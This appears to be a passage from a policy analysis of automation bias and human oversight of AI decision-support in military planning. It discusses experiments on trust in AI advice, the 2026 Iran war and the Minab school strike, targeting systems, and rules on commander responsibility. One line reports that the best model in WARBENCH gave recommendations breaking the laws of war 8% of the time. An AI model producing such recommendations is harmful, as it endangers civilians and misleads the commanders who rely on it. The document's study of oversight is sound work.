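Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew the least about AI tended to distrust it, people who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. If officers follow the same pattern, a half-day introduction to AI could make their judgement worse.

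In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants who were of similar age and had attended university. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was wrong about half the time, and the person could change their answer.

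Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of switching was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

The gap between the groups is fairly convincing, but its cause is unclear. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The public also got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, so they had less reason to stick to their answers. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, however. West Point's training was not randomly assigned, so the comparison can't show that the training caused the gap. Horowitz told Defense One that the study suggests such training could be effective, but that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average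 military right now".

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they had read that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing (8.5% against 4.6%). This is sensible if the description is accurate. But a label such as "full operational capability" might have the same effect on a staff regardless of how good the system's plans are.

Better software may also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A staff that has seen a planning tool get 50 routine plans right may barely check the next one.

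A planning staff prone to automation bias could still be better off with an AI tool. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 test in which 40 clinicians looked at knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, and automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes. The bias therefore lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, while the net gain from using AI was about nine. But that tool was good at a narrow task, and nobody has shown a comparable gain for planning a brigade attack.

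### Evidence of too little trust

Rejecting good advice can be just as deadly. In 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected what the system showed.

*What is Human in Judgment?* also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, which would make distrust far more common than overtrust. These figures are probably misleading because the study treats not switching answers as rejecting the advice. About 258 of the 516 cadet trials should have involved correct advice, and 229 were counted as rejections. But the cadets had got 77% of the practice aircraft right, so in many of those 229 trials the cadet must have already agreed with the AI.

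*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, provides better evidence. Its researchers built a close replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. They found strong evidence that participants were averse to the algorithm's recommendations, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced the aversion and made evaluations more thoughtful, according to the abstract in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*.

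The participants knew they were in a study and that nobody would die, so they may have been more careful than a tired operator in a war. Less aversion is an improvement only if the recommendations are good. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Senior officers have been surveyed too. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to rate their trust in AI systems during a large war. The description of each system varied at random in nine respects. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes had the following effects:

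| Change in the description | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths rise from the lowest level to the highest | −0.31 |
| Precision rises from moderate to the maximum | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 to +0.10 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.04 to +0.05 |

The officers trusted shared control more than either full autonomy or manual operation. Whether China or Russia also used the technology had no clear effect on their trust, even though rivalry with China is a large part of the official case for speed.

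The survey is weak evidence of what these officers would do in a headquarters. They were told how precise the system was and how many civilians it killed, which a commander can't know when approving a plan. The survey also described military technology in fairly general terms, and the officers didn't have to accept or reject a particular recommendation. Even at the highest level of civilian deaths, average trust was 0.47, close to the middle of the scale. Officers would be unlikely to feel so neutral about a real system with that record.

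The experiments are compatible if trust depends on the task and the stakes. People may accept a quick identification too easily but become suspicious when a recommendation could kill civilians. In planning, this could lead a staff to scrutinise the final recommendation but accept the map it is based on, including any false tanks shown there.

### The Iran war and the school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the largest known test of AI decision support in combat. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. Maven's main reported role was targeting, and much less is public about whether it shaped the campaign plan.

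A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but nobody knows how long officers spent on each. Many teams can work at once, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. If 20 teams had shared the work evenly around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target.

Staffing figures from before the war are more revealing. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If a hundredth of the staff handles the same number of targets in the same time, each target gets a hundredth of the human attention, so ten hours of work would become six minutes. Much of the lost work may have been copying data between computers, but some may have been checking.

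On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. Accounts of the strike mix established facts with claims that nobody has confirmed in public:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children | Broad agreement, with totals from 150 to 175 |
| US forces carried it out | A UN mission, and press accounts citing US officials |
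| Outdated intelligence and imagery, ignored warnings, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI contributed | Press accounts, some of which cite officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review |
| Maven recommended the school as a target | A Bloomberg report |
| A human made the final decision | The belief of retired general David Petraeus |
| Palantir's software was not at fault | Palantir, which says there is no evidence that it was |

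The UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's denial.

The Pentagon began investigating the Iran school strike in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also relays a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported on 13 July, in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, that lawmakers were calling for the findings to be released. The Pentagon had still not published them on 26 November.

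Some headlines go much further. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relies on the Bloomberg investigation, but Erfan's own summary of it lists AI as one of several contributing factors.

Palantir's denial and the reports of over-reliance could both be true. Software that works as designed will recommend the wrong target if its records are out of date. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Outdated records can cause the same kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Washington blamed outdated maps and databases.

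Petraeus's belief that a human decided is plausible, but it concerns formal authority. To judge whether anyone exercised effective judgement, investigators would need to know whether the officer who approved the strike could see how old the imagery was, had received the reported warnings, and had time to ask about either. If the officer didn't know the imagery's age or about the warnings, a human did approve the strike, but on poor information.

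Even if every approval is sound, perhaps nobody decided on the campaign as a whole. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) points out that decision-support systems can let armies find and attack more lawful targets, faster. Steven Feldstein, a former US official also at Carnegie, told O'Connor that these systems don't address whether more strikes bring victory, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with winning. Officers may each judge one target at a time, while the total of 13,000 results from how many the system can process.

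Commanders can also make the important choice long before they see a target. According to early reports, operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of suspected fighters in Gaza, had only seconds to review each name. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept. Suppose a commander accepts any identification with at least 95% confidence. If the confidence figures are accurate, a list of 1,000 targets could contain up to 50 mistakes. The commander who chooses 95% is deciding to accept that risk without knowing who might be misidentified.

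### What the rules cover

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kahn and colleagues cite it among the national policies meant to ensure human oversight. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive leaves a large gap because it doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks COAs.

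Rosen and Anderson-Samways have the better argument about planning tools. The directive applies to a drone that selects and attacks a target, but not to a tool that ranks the southern crossing first, even though that ranking could affect far more lives. Even for weapons, the directive is open to interpretation, since "appropriate" does not mean a person must approve every shot.

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger is that people will hand too much of their thinking to the machines they work with. It says this can happen however autonomous the machines are, which is another reason to look beyond autonomous weapons.

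Rosen and Anderson-Samways would add guidelines for decision-support systems to the directive and require lawyers to review these systems as a "means or method of warfare". Defining which systems to include is difficult, because a fuel spreadsheet also supports decisions. A workable rule might cover any software that proposes what to attack or ranks plans for a commander, and exclude software that only calculates or formats. Congress has separately told the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, which could eventually supply some of the missing tests.

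ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that US law guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might be enough to stop an obvious mistake but is far too short to judge a course of action, and the proposal doesn't cover planning.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, which the United States launched in 2023, had the support of nearly 60 countries by October 2024. It covers military AI in general but is not legally binding. It urges states to train both the people who use military AI and those who approve its use, partly to reduce automation bias. The May 2025 draft from a UN group of experts also calls for measures against automation bias, but only for autonomous weapons.

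The Pentagon lists decision support and operational planning among its priorities for faster use of AI, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). About 550 people have used Maven at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible use of AI call for clear human responsibility, but neither they nor the US directive sets a minimum time for considering a plan or requires commanders to see the rejected options.

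China also officially favours keeping weapons under human control. It called for this in a 2021 paper for UN arms-control talks, and in November 2024 it agreed with the United States that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These statements don't cover ordinary planning. Probasco and colleagues note that the Chinese army has asked firms for software to model the decisions of battalion and company commanders.

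Israel's position on formal authority is similar. Its armed forces hold that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force, according to the law journal *JUSTICE*.

### The law on a commander's responsibility

Armies hold commanders responsible for everything their units do or fail to do, and using software doesn't change that. A commander can lose their job for signing a bad AI-written plan, though criminal liability is narrower than this general responsibility.

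Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be held criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or had reason to know of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Software can't commit a crime, so the doctrine fits poorly when its bad recommendation causes a disaster. A court would instead have to look at the commander's own decision.

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. A commander can't leave this check to the planning tool, because even for the best model in WARBENCH, 8% of recommendations broke the laws of war.

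The law sets no minimum time for checking a target, and how much checking is feasible depends partly on the time available. Two minutes may be all officers have if the enemy is about to fire, but if they have two minutes because their headquarters chose to process hundreds of targets a day, it is much less clear that further checking was impossible.

Courts also judge commanders on the information reasonably available at the time, and an honest, reasonable mistake is generally not a war crime. A commander could therefore rely in good faith on a false AI report, kill civilians, and not be guilty of a crime. The same could happen with a false report from a human analyst, but investigators can question the analyst. They can reconstruct what the software showed only if somebody kept the records.

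### Measures that could preserve judgement

Training people and showing them the separate pieces of evidence behind a recommendation both have some experimental support. The other measures are mostly sensible ideas that nobody has tested on commanders.

In a hiring experiment that BrainFacts describes, people relied less blindly on AI when they saw ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score. Emphasising that they were responsible for the final decision did not help. The proposal to name an accountable person for each AI-assisted engagement would therefore make it easier to find out afterwards who decided, but it may not improve that person's decisions. The Israeli experiments also support showing more of the evidence. For the river crossing, the tool could list expected losses, crossing time and the source of each enemy position, so the commander can see which item the recommendation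 depends on.

The best evidence for training is the West Point comparison. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend combining training with better design and procedures. Their cases include incidents with Tesla cars, airliners and military air defences, in which automation bias could lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors, so experience alone is not much protection.

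Commanders can also write down their intent and the criteria for judging COAs before they see any AI options. At the river, the commander might write that the brigade must cross where the enemy's reserve can't reach it within an hour. When the tool recommends the south, the commander would then know to ask how anyone knows where the reserve is. This adds little work, because US Army doctrine already puts both steps before COA development. But it could also make a commander stick with a poor first idea. The aircraft experiment didn't test whether committing first helps, because everyone in it answered before seeing the advice.

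Recording the reasons for each acceptance or rejection would help a headquarters tell justified trust from rubber-stamping. Suppose a commander accepts 36 of 40 recommendations in a year. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the commander is rubber-stamping, because the tool may have been right 36 times. If a later review finds that six of the 40 were bad and that the commander rejected only one of those six, then the commander's approval was a weak safeguard, and the other three rejections were of good advice. The recorded reasons need to be specific, since an entry such as "staff concurs" would satisfy the procedure without explaining the decision.

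A stopping rule specifies in advance when a plan may not go ahead. For example, the brigade could decide not to issue the crossing order while its estimate of the reserve's position rests on a single source, or on images more than three days old. If the press accounts of Minab are right, a limit on the age of imagery might have made somebody look again. Commanders would need the power to waive such a rule, because waiting can also lead to deaths, but they should have to record why. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that judgement risks becoming procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. A stopping rule would also become a formality if commanders always waived it.

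Finally, staffs could plan some problems without AI. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeated deference to AI may erode officers' ability to make their own complex assessments, but they give no measurements of how fast this happens. The risk is probably greatest for junior officers who have never built a plan by hand, since they would have little basis for judging the software's work. A staff might do one exercise in four unaided and record how long planning took and what reviewers found wrong. This would keep the staff able to work when its computers fail and produce unaided plans to compare with AI-assisted ones, a comparison many trials so far have lacked.
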